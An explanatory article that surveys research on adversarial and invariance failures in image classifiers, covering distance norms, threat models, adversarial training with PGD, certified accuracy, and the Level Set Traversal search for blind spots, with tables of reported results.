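# Blind spots and certified robustness in image classifiers, and whether mitigations hold beyond their threat models

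## What does it mean for an image classifier to react too much or too little?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goose", "cleaver" or the digit 3. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the parameters) come from training on many labelled pictures. On some standard test sets they match or exceed human accuracy, but they can still fail in two opposite ways. A classifier reacts too much when a change that no person would notice alters its prediction, and too little when its prediction stays the same after the picture has plainly become something else.

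In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made it widely known that image classifiers can react too much. For every sample they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification. Work on classifiers that react too little began about five years later. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) discusses both failures, calling them over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity.

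### Images as lists of numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, or vector. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the convention of representing a greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels as a vector of *hw* numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which is why limits on changes to them often appear as fractions such as 4/255.

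Most of the research uses three public collections of labelled images. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and users normally crop and rescale them before classification.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Usual image size | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
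| ImageNet | Colour photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 150,528 |

The network computes a score (a logit) for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If $z_j$ is the score for class $j$, the confidence is $f^j(x) = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is the class with the highest confidence, but even a prediction with high confidence can be wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of deliberately altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

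The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the model assigns to that class. An ordinary softmax classifier has no "none of these" option, so the decision regions together fill the whole space of possible images, including pictures of pure static. Two narrower sets are useful for studying under-sensitivity. The level set of a class at confidence *p* contains every input for which the model's confidence in that class is exactly *p*, and the superlevel set contains every input for which it is at least *p*. When *p* is above 0.5, the superlevel set lies inside the class's decision region, because no other class can have a higher confidence.

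### Measuring the size of a change

Once images are vectors, there are three common ways to calculate the size of the difference between two of them. For example, if a greyscale image of four pixels changes from (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5), the differences are 0, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.

- The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
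- The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference. Here it is 0.4.

The choice of distance matters because the three can rank changes differently. Brightening all four pixels of the original by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 4, an L2 distance of 0.2 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. This is the larger of the two changes by L0 but the smaller by L2 and L-infinity.

Size also depends on the number of pixels. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 8/255, which can produce an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14) is much tighter. A change of that size, spread evenly over the same image, moves each number by only about 0.0025, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Robustness figures for different norms are therefore not comparable just because their radii look similar.

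### Two definitions of failure

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both failures precisely. Its definitions use a labelling oracle, $\mathcal{O}$, which gives the true label of any image, or a "garbage" label when the image shows nothing that belongs to a class. In practice, the oracle is the agreed judgement of human viewers. Both definitions start from an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, so that $f(x) = \mathcal{O}(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and both set a distance limit $\varepsilon$.

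A sensitivity adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ for which $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The definition assumes that changes of this size don't change the true label, so the new prediction counts as an error, but the formula has no condition on the true label.

An invariance adversarial example is an altered image $x'$ within the same distance for which the classifier's label stays the same, $f(x') = f(x)$, although the true label changes, $\mathcal{O}(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$. The new true label must be a real class, so smearing a digit into an unreadable blot does not count. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change, though overly invariant models still label it 3.

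A computer can confirm that a classifier reacts too much by running it on the original and altered images, but only people can confirm that it reacts too little. Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to human labellers and accepted that a digit's label had changed when more than 70% of them agreed on the new one.

The distance limit in the second definition is deliberate. Without it, every ordinary mistake would qualify: if a classifier takes some untouched 3 for an 8, that 3 would be an "invariance example" for any 8 in the dataset. The notion of a blind spot drops the limit and avoids this triviality by another route. A blind spot is an image that people place in one class and the model confidently places in another, and it must be reachable from an image of that other class without loss of confidence along the way. Balasubramanian and colleagues find such images with an algorithm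 that moves from a source image towards a target image while staying in or near a level set. (Szegedy and colleagues had used the words "blind spots" for the opposite failure, so the term needs care in older papers.)

### Threat models

Neither definition specifies which norm to use or how large $\varepsilon$ should be. Researchers set both in a threat model, which limits what an attacker may change and know. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Researchers usually describe the capabilities with a norm and a radius. For example, the robust ImageNet models that Balasubramanian and colleagues examined were trained against changes of at most 4/255 in L-infinity distance.

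An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, which at most allows sending in images and reading the output. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, on the old security principle that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design. A defence that holds under white-box access also holds under black-box access, but not necessarily the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common evaluation setting in the robustness literature, because it permits the strongest attacks.

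A threat model also makes the claims for a defence testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change does not refute the claim, though it may well show that the defence has little practical use.

Small norm balls (all images within a small radius of a given one) became the standard threat model for several reasons. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that changes too small to see do not normally alter what a picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that because an image stored with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller differences. This argument favours L-infinity distance, which limits the change to each value separately.

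They also explained how such small changes can have large effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have an average size of *m*. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only $\varepsilon$. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, and showed that changing each pixel value by 0.007 could alter an ImageNet network's prediction.

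L-infinity distance is an imperfect stand-in for whether two images look alike. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a viewer, but every pixel has flipped and the L-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. A large radius can also include images that no longer show the original object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier. They made the point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

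A more basic objection is that real attackers seldom need to be subtle. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate cropping, added borders or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm balls match real threats poorly, but they argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. That justifies norm balls as a minimum test, but it gives no reason to expect a model that passes to withstand anything else.

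### Training against the worst case

The most influential empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst altered versions of each image that an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the change to the image. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the confidence in the correct label falls (commonly the negative logarithm of that confidence). The inner part searches for the change within the permitted radius that gives the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss small on average.

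Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted radius of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
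3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or has left the valid range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and train the network on the result with the original label.

For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel that started at 120 could end anywhere from 112 to 128. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, on the 0 to 1 scale. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of the full size $\varepsilon$. It needs less computation, but networks trained on it at larger radii learned to handle only its outputs and showed no robustness to PGD.

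PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

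"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. Small networks trained against a strong attack learned nothing useful and predicted the same class for every image.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a given attack, so it should be reported with the attack used. At the same permitted radius, the same CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Each figure is an upper estimate of the network's robustness because a stronger attack may lower it.

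A defence's measured robustness can drop drastically under stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images. Because of such failures, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence to defeat it.

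A certificate replaces the search for a damaging change with a proof that none exists. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), defines the task as finding the smallest margin, within a permitted radius of the image, between the confidence in the correct label and the confidence in each other class. If all of these minimums are above zero, the prediction cannot change within that radius. The distance over which the proof holds is the certified radius, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. Some methods' proofs hold only with a stated high probability, such as 99.9%.

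The exact margin is generally too hard to compute for large networks, so most methods calculate a lower bound on it instead. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose to show that it is safe. The network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for one CIFAR-10 network with 81.1% accuracy on unaltered images. The attack figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

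| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At the smallest radius, the two methods leave about one test image in sixteen undecided. At three times that radius, they leave more than one in five undecided. We cannot tell from the data how much of the undecided share comes from weak attacks and how much from loose proofs.

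Like the first of the two definitions, both measures count the original label as correct everywhere inside the ball, and neither uses human judgments of the altered images. If the ball contains an image that people would place in another class, a certificate for that ball proves that the classifier mislabels that image.

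## How are blind spots found, and how large are they?

A blind spot may be as far from its source image as one photograph is from another, well outside the small balls that attacks and certificates normally cover. A search for one has to move that far while keeping the model's confidence in the source class high. Researchers first looked for pairs of dissimilar images that produce the same internal activations in a network, without tracing a path between them.

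### Images that share activations

A network computes its class scores in layers, and the numbers that a layer passes on are its activations. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues altered one image so that its activations matched those of another. As Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the attack, it starts from an image $x_1$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

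$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \| f_L(x_1 + \delta) - f_L(x_2) \|$$

where $f_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$ and $x_2$ is an image of another class. Attackers often choose a layer close to the class scores, so a good match usually changes the prediction too. The altered image still looks like $x_1$, which makes this a sensitivity attack. But a successful match also means that two pictures with nothing in common have become nearly interchangeable for every later layer.

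*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) applied the same idea to CLIP and ImageBind, two models that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use. Changes too small to notice could give an image nearly the same embedding as a quite different one. ImageBind then assigned the images with matching embeddings to the same class, whatever they showed. This is partly because an embedding contains fewer numbers than the image, so there must be directions in which the image can change while the embedding, to a first approximation, stays the same.

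Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues first pointed out under-sensitivity in classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They worked backwards from activations to images using invertible networks, which never give two different images the same complete set of outputs, so each image can be recovered exactly from its outputs. They kept the activations that determine the class, altered the others, and calculated which image would produce the result. The images changed greatly, but the classification stayed the same.

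However, most classifiers are not invertible. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on MNIST models does not need invertibility, but it starts from the nearest training image of another class, and its alignment step alone takes minutes per image.

### Level Set Traversal step by step

Balasubramanian and colleagues designed Level Set Traversal (LST) to work on any network with usable gradients and any pair of images. It starts at a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, in steps that barely change the network's confidence in "goose".

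A short argument shows which steps have this property. Let $p(x)$ be the model's confidence in the source class, and suppose that a point travels along a curve $\gamma(t)$ inside one level set. The confidence is then constant along the curve, so its rate of change is zero:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, p(\gamma(t)) = \nabla p(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t) = 0$$

Here $\nabla p$ is the gradient and $\gamma'(t)$ is the direction of travel. Two non-zero vectors are perpendicular when their dot product is zero, so LST moves at right angles to the gradient, whereas an attack such as PGD follows it to change the confidence quickly. LST has many directions to choose from, because an ImageNet image has 150,528 dimensions and this condition removes only one.

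Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a level set is a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the image space if the function is continuously differentiable and its gradient is never zero on the set. ResNet-50, one of their test models, is not continuously differentiable everywhere, because its ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, which puts creases in the function. The argument still applies between the creases.

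The algorithm runs as follows, with the settings that they used for ImageNet:

1. Start with $x$ equal to the source image.
2. Calculate the remaining difference from the target, $\Delta x = x_t - x$.
3. Calculate $g$, the gradient of the loss for the source class. The loss depends only on the confidence in that class, so $g$ is perpendicular to the same level sets.
4. Subtract from $\Delta x$ the part that lies along $g$, which is $\frac{g \cdot \Delta x}{\|g\|^2}\, g$, and move by 1% of what remains.
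5. Take a further small step against $g$, which raises the confidence. This step may change each pixel value by at most 0.002.
6. If the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to 400 times.

Step 5 is necessary because the perpendicular direction preserves confidence exactly only for infinitely small steps. On a curved level set, any finite step ends slightly off the surface. Balasubramanian and colleagues also smooth this correction with a moving average over the iterations.

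A two-pixel example shows how one iteration works. The current image is (0.2, 0.3), the target is (0.7, 0.8) and the gradient of the loss is (0.4, −0.2). The difference between the target and the current image is (0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the squared length of the gradient is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. The part of the difference along the gradient is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times the gradient, or (0.2, −0.1). Subtracting this part leaves (0.3, 0.6), and 1% of that is (0.003, 0.006). The correction in step 5 is −0.002 times the gradient, or (−0.0008, 0.0004). Adding both changes to the current image gives (0.2022, 0.3064).

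The LST step reduces the distance to the target from 0.707 to 0.701 and lowers the loss by about 0.0004. A 1% step straight towards the target would have reduced the distance to 0.700 but raised the loss by about 0.001.

With two pixels, the search can only move back and forth along one line, and it soon gets stuck. With 150,528 dimensions, the projection in step 4 removes very little of $\Delta x$. If the gradient were unrelated to the direction of the target, the removed part would typically be about 0.25% of the length of $\Delta x$.

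The method is fairly fast. On one GPU, 400 iterations took 102 seconds for a batch of 100 images, about four times as long as a PGD attack with 100 steps. It depends on informative gradients, so for models with random or non-differentiable components it would need the same modifications that attackers use against such defences, and usually many more iterations.

### Results on ImageNet

The slides for *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues) show a photograph of a goose that a ResNet-50 classifies as "goose" with 0.997 confidence, and one of a terrier for which its confidence in "goose" is 0. The paper's Level Set Traversal (LST) algorithm changed the goose photograph step by step until it looked like the terrier, and the model's confidence in "goose" stayed very high along the whole path.

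Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a normally trained and an adversarially trained version of each of two networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The researchers ran roughly 5,000 searches per model, all with the same settings, using about 1,000 source images and five randomly chosen targets of other classes per source.

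They compared each final image with its target using L-infinity distance, RMSE, SSIM and LPIPS. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in another network, and lower values mean greater similarity.

| Model | RMSE | L-infinity | SSIM | LPIPS |
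|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

The normal ResNet-50's RMSE of 0.008 is about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is hard to see. With the adversarially trained models, the search ended further from the target, and some individual pixel values were very far from it. Traces of the source image remain visible in the outputs for the adversarially trained DeiT-S.

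Balasubramanian and colleagues collected no human labels for these images, relying instead on the four measures and their own inspection. The lack of labels hardly matters for the normal models, because people are unlikely to mistake a terrier for a goose after a change of two or three steps per value. It matters more for the adversarially trained DeiT-S, whose average LPIPS of 0.219 is a substantial visible difference. Some of its outputs may look like mixtures of two objects, and people might give them the target's label, the source's label or neither.

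The small distances also mean that a blind spot of the normal ResNet-50 can count as both kinds of failure. It gets the same prediction as the goose photograph despite looking completely different, and a different prediction from the terrier photograph, which it looks almost identical to. An ordinary targeted attack on the terrier photograph could produce a similar-looking image, so the endpoint alone is not new, but LST also finds a high-confidence path to it from the goose.

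To compare adversarial examples with LST outputs, Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of images and made a targeted adversarial example from one image in each pair, aiming for the class of the other. They then gradually blended each adversarial example with the other image in its pair. The normal ResNet-50 was confident in the target class at both ends, but its median confidence fell to almost zero in between. Along the straight lines from source images to LST outputs, its median confidence stayed close to 1.

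### Confidence along lines and across triangles

The path that LST takes may bend, but confidence in the source class was also high along the straight line between its two ends. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured this by averaging the confidence along each line. They also formed triangles with the source image at one corner and two of its blind spots at the others, so that each point in a triangle is a weighted blend of the three images. Five blind spots give ten triangles per source, and they sampled 66 evenly spaced points in each.

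| Model | Source image | Straight lines | Triangles | Share of triangle within 0.1 of source | Share within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71–0.73 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

The first three columns of figures are mean confidences. For the normal DeiT-S, the last column gives the shares within 0.2 and within 0.3. For two of the models, mean confidence is higher along the lines than at the source images, because step 5 keeps raising it. Strictly speaking, the search therefore stays in a superlevel set rather than on a single level set.

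The normal ResNet-50's confidence changes abruptly within the triangles. 51% of the points are within 0.1 of the source's confidence and 54% are within 0.3, so only about 3% fall between those two limits. About half of an average triangle has nearly full confidence, and most of the rest has almost none. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 keeps its confidence over a much larger share of its triangles.

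The triangle averages also count the straight lines a second time. A regular triangular grid of 66 points has 11 points along each side, so if it includes the edges, 21 of the 66 points lie on the two lines that leave the source image. Without those points, the mean would be roughly 0.37 for the normal ResNet-50 and 0.78 for the adversarially trained one, so the two networks differ more away from the lines.

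These figures describe two-dimensional triangles in a space of 150,528 dimensions, so none of them measures a volume. LST also selects the triangles' corners for their high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention shapes with more corners as a possible extension, but the number of points needed to sample them grows very quickly with their dimension.

### The star-like structure

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A set is star-like if it contains a point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside. A five-pointed star is star-like around its middle but not convex, since the line between two neighbouring tips leaves the shape.

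Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a star-like substructure in the high-confidence region around a source image, with the source at the centre and a limb running to each blind spot. They suggest that there may be as many limbs as there are images in all other classes, so they expect under-sensitivity to be hard to remove. They extrapolate that number from only five random targets per source, though the search worked so consistently that many more than five limbs seem likely.

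Any collection of straight lines from one point is star-like by definition, so finding a star-like "substructure" shows only that such lines exist within the superlevel set and does not describe the whole set. In the paper's comparison with targeted attacks, the adversarial examples belonged to the same high-confidence set as the real image, but the straight line between them left it, so the whole set is not star-like around an ordinary photograph.

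The limbs also end abruptly. When Balasubramanian and colleagues extended a line even slightly beyond the LST output, the model's confidence in the source class dropped rapidly.

The explanation for the straight lines relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Within one piece the gradient is constant, so a line preserves confidence if it is perpendicular to that gradient. A line that crosses *n* pieces has to be perpendicular to up to *n* gradients, which typically still leaves a (*d* − *n*)-dimensional space of directions in a *d*-dimensional input space. This shows that confidence-preserving lines can exist, but not that one must lead to any particular terrier image.

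Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how the loss of a GoogLeNet (an older ImageNet classifier) changes along the straight line between two images. They used 5,000 pairs of real photographs of the same class, and 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example aimed at the photograph's class. For each line, they recorded how far the loss rose above its value at the worse of the two ends. The median rise was 0.47 for the real pairs, which lowers the confidence by a little over a third, and 5.30 for the adversarial pairs, which leaves only about 0.5% of it. The loss therefore usually rises only a little between two real photographs of the same class, and the LST lines resemble those lines more than the lines to ordinary adversarial examples, although the networks differ.

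Vrabel and colleagues could also get around the barriers. They took the point with the highest loss on a line, adjusted it slightly to lower its loss, and drew a new path through it. One such detour was enough in their examples with real images, while adversarial examples needed several. They found a low-loss path in every case they tested.

They obtained the same result with an untrained ResNet18, where the loss stayed below 0.001 along a path of four straight segments. They conjecture that inputs with similar predictions are almost always connected when the number of dimensions is very large. To argue for this, they divide the input space into tiny cubes and consider whether a chain of neighbouring cubes with similar outputs joins two points. They do not present the argument as a proof because it assumes that the cubes' outputs are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

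If untrained networks also have connected paths between a goose image and a terrier image classified as a goose, such a path reveals little about what a trained network has learned. The path's straightness and how easily a search reaches any chosen target are better evidence of a defect.

### How much do the search settings decide?

In a separate test on 500 images, Balasubramanian and colleagues varied the settings of LST on the normal ResNet-50. The results make it possible to check how much resistance the search met. Each iteration moves the image by 1% of the remaining difference, minus the part along the gradient. If the projection and the correction cost nothing, the distance would shrink by exactly 1% each time and would equal the starting distance multiplied by $0.99^m$ after *m* iterations. A starting RMSE of 0.385 fits the measurements closely:

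| Iterations | Measured RMSE | 0.385 × 0.99^m | Mean triangle confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.56 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues do not give this formula, but it also predicts their results for other step sizes. With steps of 0.1%, for example, it gives 0.258 after 400 iterations, and they measured 0.257.

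The search on the normal ResNet-50 was therefore almost unobstructed. This strengthens the finding that blind spots exist near arbitrary targets. It also means the RMSE of 0.008 mainly reflects the decision to stop after 400 iterations, not a property of the network. With steps of 5%, the average distance fell to 0.004, about one intensity level on the 0 to 255 scale.

The search depends on the correction in step 5. Without it, the average RMSE after the search was 0.093, more than ten times as large as with it. A correction one-tenth of the usual size was enough to bring it down to 0.007. So the normal network does respond to the difference between a goose and a terrier. Its confidence holds along the path between them only with the help of many tiny adjustments of the kind that adversarial attacks use.

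For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the final RMSE of 0.029 is about four times what an unobstructed search would leave, so this network did slow the search down. That complicates the comparison of triangles, because triangle confidence in the table is higher when the search stops early. After 100 iterations, an unobstructed search has gone 63% of the way, so all three corners still contain much of the source image and the triangle has only about 40% of its full area.

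A fairer comparison would use outputs at equal distances from their targets. Interpolating between the normal network's results at 200 and 300 iterations gives a triangle confidence of about 0.64 at an RMSE of 0.029. By this estimate, the early stop accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.27 gap between 0.56 and 0.83, leaving about 0.19 unexplained. The correction is rough because RMSE does not show that the adversarially trained network's outputs differ from their targets by large amounts in a few places. Still, the early stop is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

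DeiT-S shows the opposite trend. Its mean triangle confidence is 0.68 after normal training and 0.59 after adversarial training, even though the adversarially trained version's outputs stopped further from their targets, which should have raised the figure. Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the unclear trend to that model's low confidence in the source images. Dividing by the source confidence gives nearly the same figure for both versions, 0.80 after normal training and 0.78 after adversarial training. The same calculation for ResNet-50 gives 0.57 after normal training and 0.94 after adversarial training.

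On CIFAR-10, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared a normally trained network with three that other researchers had trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Triangle confidence was 0.86 for the normal network and 0.89, 0.87 and 0.79 for the others. But the distances to the targets differed far more between networks than on ImageNet, with an RMSE of 0.020 for the normal network and between 0.109 and 0.127 for the others. The triangles are therefore hardly comparable, and at the larger distances it is less certain that people would label the outputs as the target class.

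The slides state without qualification that adversarially trained models are "significantly more under-sensitive". The measurements clearly support this for one pair of ImageNet networks. The reported standard deviations describe variation between images, so they do not show how much the result would change if the networks were retrained.

### A search without gradients or targets

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) address the same question in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches without a target image for pictures that are as different as possible from a reference but to which one chosen unit in the network, such as the one that computes the score for "cup", responds about as strongly as it does to the reference.

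A separate network generates the pictures from codes of 4,096 numbers. In each round, the program measures each picture's distance from the reference, which should be large, and the change in the unit's response, which should be small. It keeps the pictures that no other picture beats on both counts, and an evolutionary algorithm derives new codes from them. The method needs only the network's responses, not gradients, so it could also work on living neurons.

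Besides pixel distance, Tausani and colleagues maximised the difference between activations at a middle or a late layer. On a ResNet50, maximising pixel distance mostly changed brightness and contrast, maximising the difference at the middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it at the late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

They tested 77 class units of a ResNet50 adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3. Each unit's reference was a synthetic image that excites it as strongly as possible. The pictures ended at an average L2 distance of 271 from the reference, an RMSE of about 0.70, while the unit's response fell by 34% on average. For comparison, two random photographs in the LST experiment differ by an RMSE of about 0.385, by the estimate above.

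Unlike the LST study, this one included human judgements. In a further experiment that started from natural photographs, 25 participants assigned each resulting picture to one of 12 categories. They recognised pictures from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the normal one, but the advantage shrank when the method used later layers. Recognition for the adversarially trained network was best with pixel distance and declined with depth, whereas for the normal network it was best with the late layer.

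These pictures are not necessarily blind spots. The network is right to respond to a cup seen from a new angle if people still recognise the cup. When people do not recognise it, the picture may show nothing recognisable or may show something else, and a forced choice among 12 categories cannot distinguish the two. The method also preserves only one unit's score, so the final prediction, which depends on the scores of all classes, may change.

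It probably also misses most of what LST finds. Tausani and colleagues note that their generator tends to produce images with natural-looking statistics and leaves out fine, high-frequency patterns. LST outputs for normal networks depend on small pixel-level adjustments, which such a generator may be unable to produce.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study is known to have repeated the 2023 LST measurements on newer image classifiers. Sadasivan, a co-author of the 2023 paper, restates the star-like finding in his doctoral dissertation, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025). Vrabel and colleagues cite the 2023 paper, but they studied connections between images with similar predictions in older networks and did not reproduce its tables. Tausani and colleagues included a vision transformer but used a different method and measures.

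Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show a related failure. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six examples in which three such models, among them Qwen3-VL, gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.99. Removing the relevant part of the image left the answer practically unchanged. This is under-sensitivity in a broad sense, but the test deletes evidence instead of turning one object into another, and six selected examples do not show how common the problem is. None of the published work described here tests whether current models have high-confidence lines to arbitrary targets, as the ResNet-50 of 2023 did.

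## Can making a classifier robust cause blind spots?

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 stayed confident across more of the space between a source image and its blind spots than a normally trained one did. Tramèr and colleagues had already given a general reason to expect this. Adversarial training and certification both reward a classifier for giving the same answer everywhere within a set distance of an image, even if some pictures within that distance show something else.

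*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same study, describes the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same answer. No attack can change its prediction, but it also ignores every change of class. The paper adds that oversensitivity and excessive invariance need not be linked in general, because even a simple linear model can greatly amplify some changes to its input and completely ignore others. The trade-off arises when the region where the prediction stays constant includes images of another class.

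The argument concerns invariance adversarial examples, which are not always blind spots. A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same along the path from the original image to such an example, but the model's confidence may still fall.

### Why one radius cannot prevent both failures

Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and an altered version, at an L2 distance of 19, in which a pineapple has replaced the bird. They also added random noise of the same L2 size to the original, and the goldfinch remained plainly visible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noisy image, but L2 distance alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

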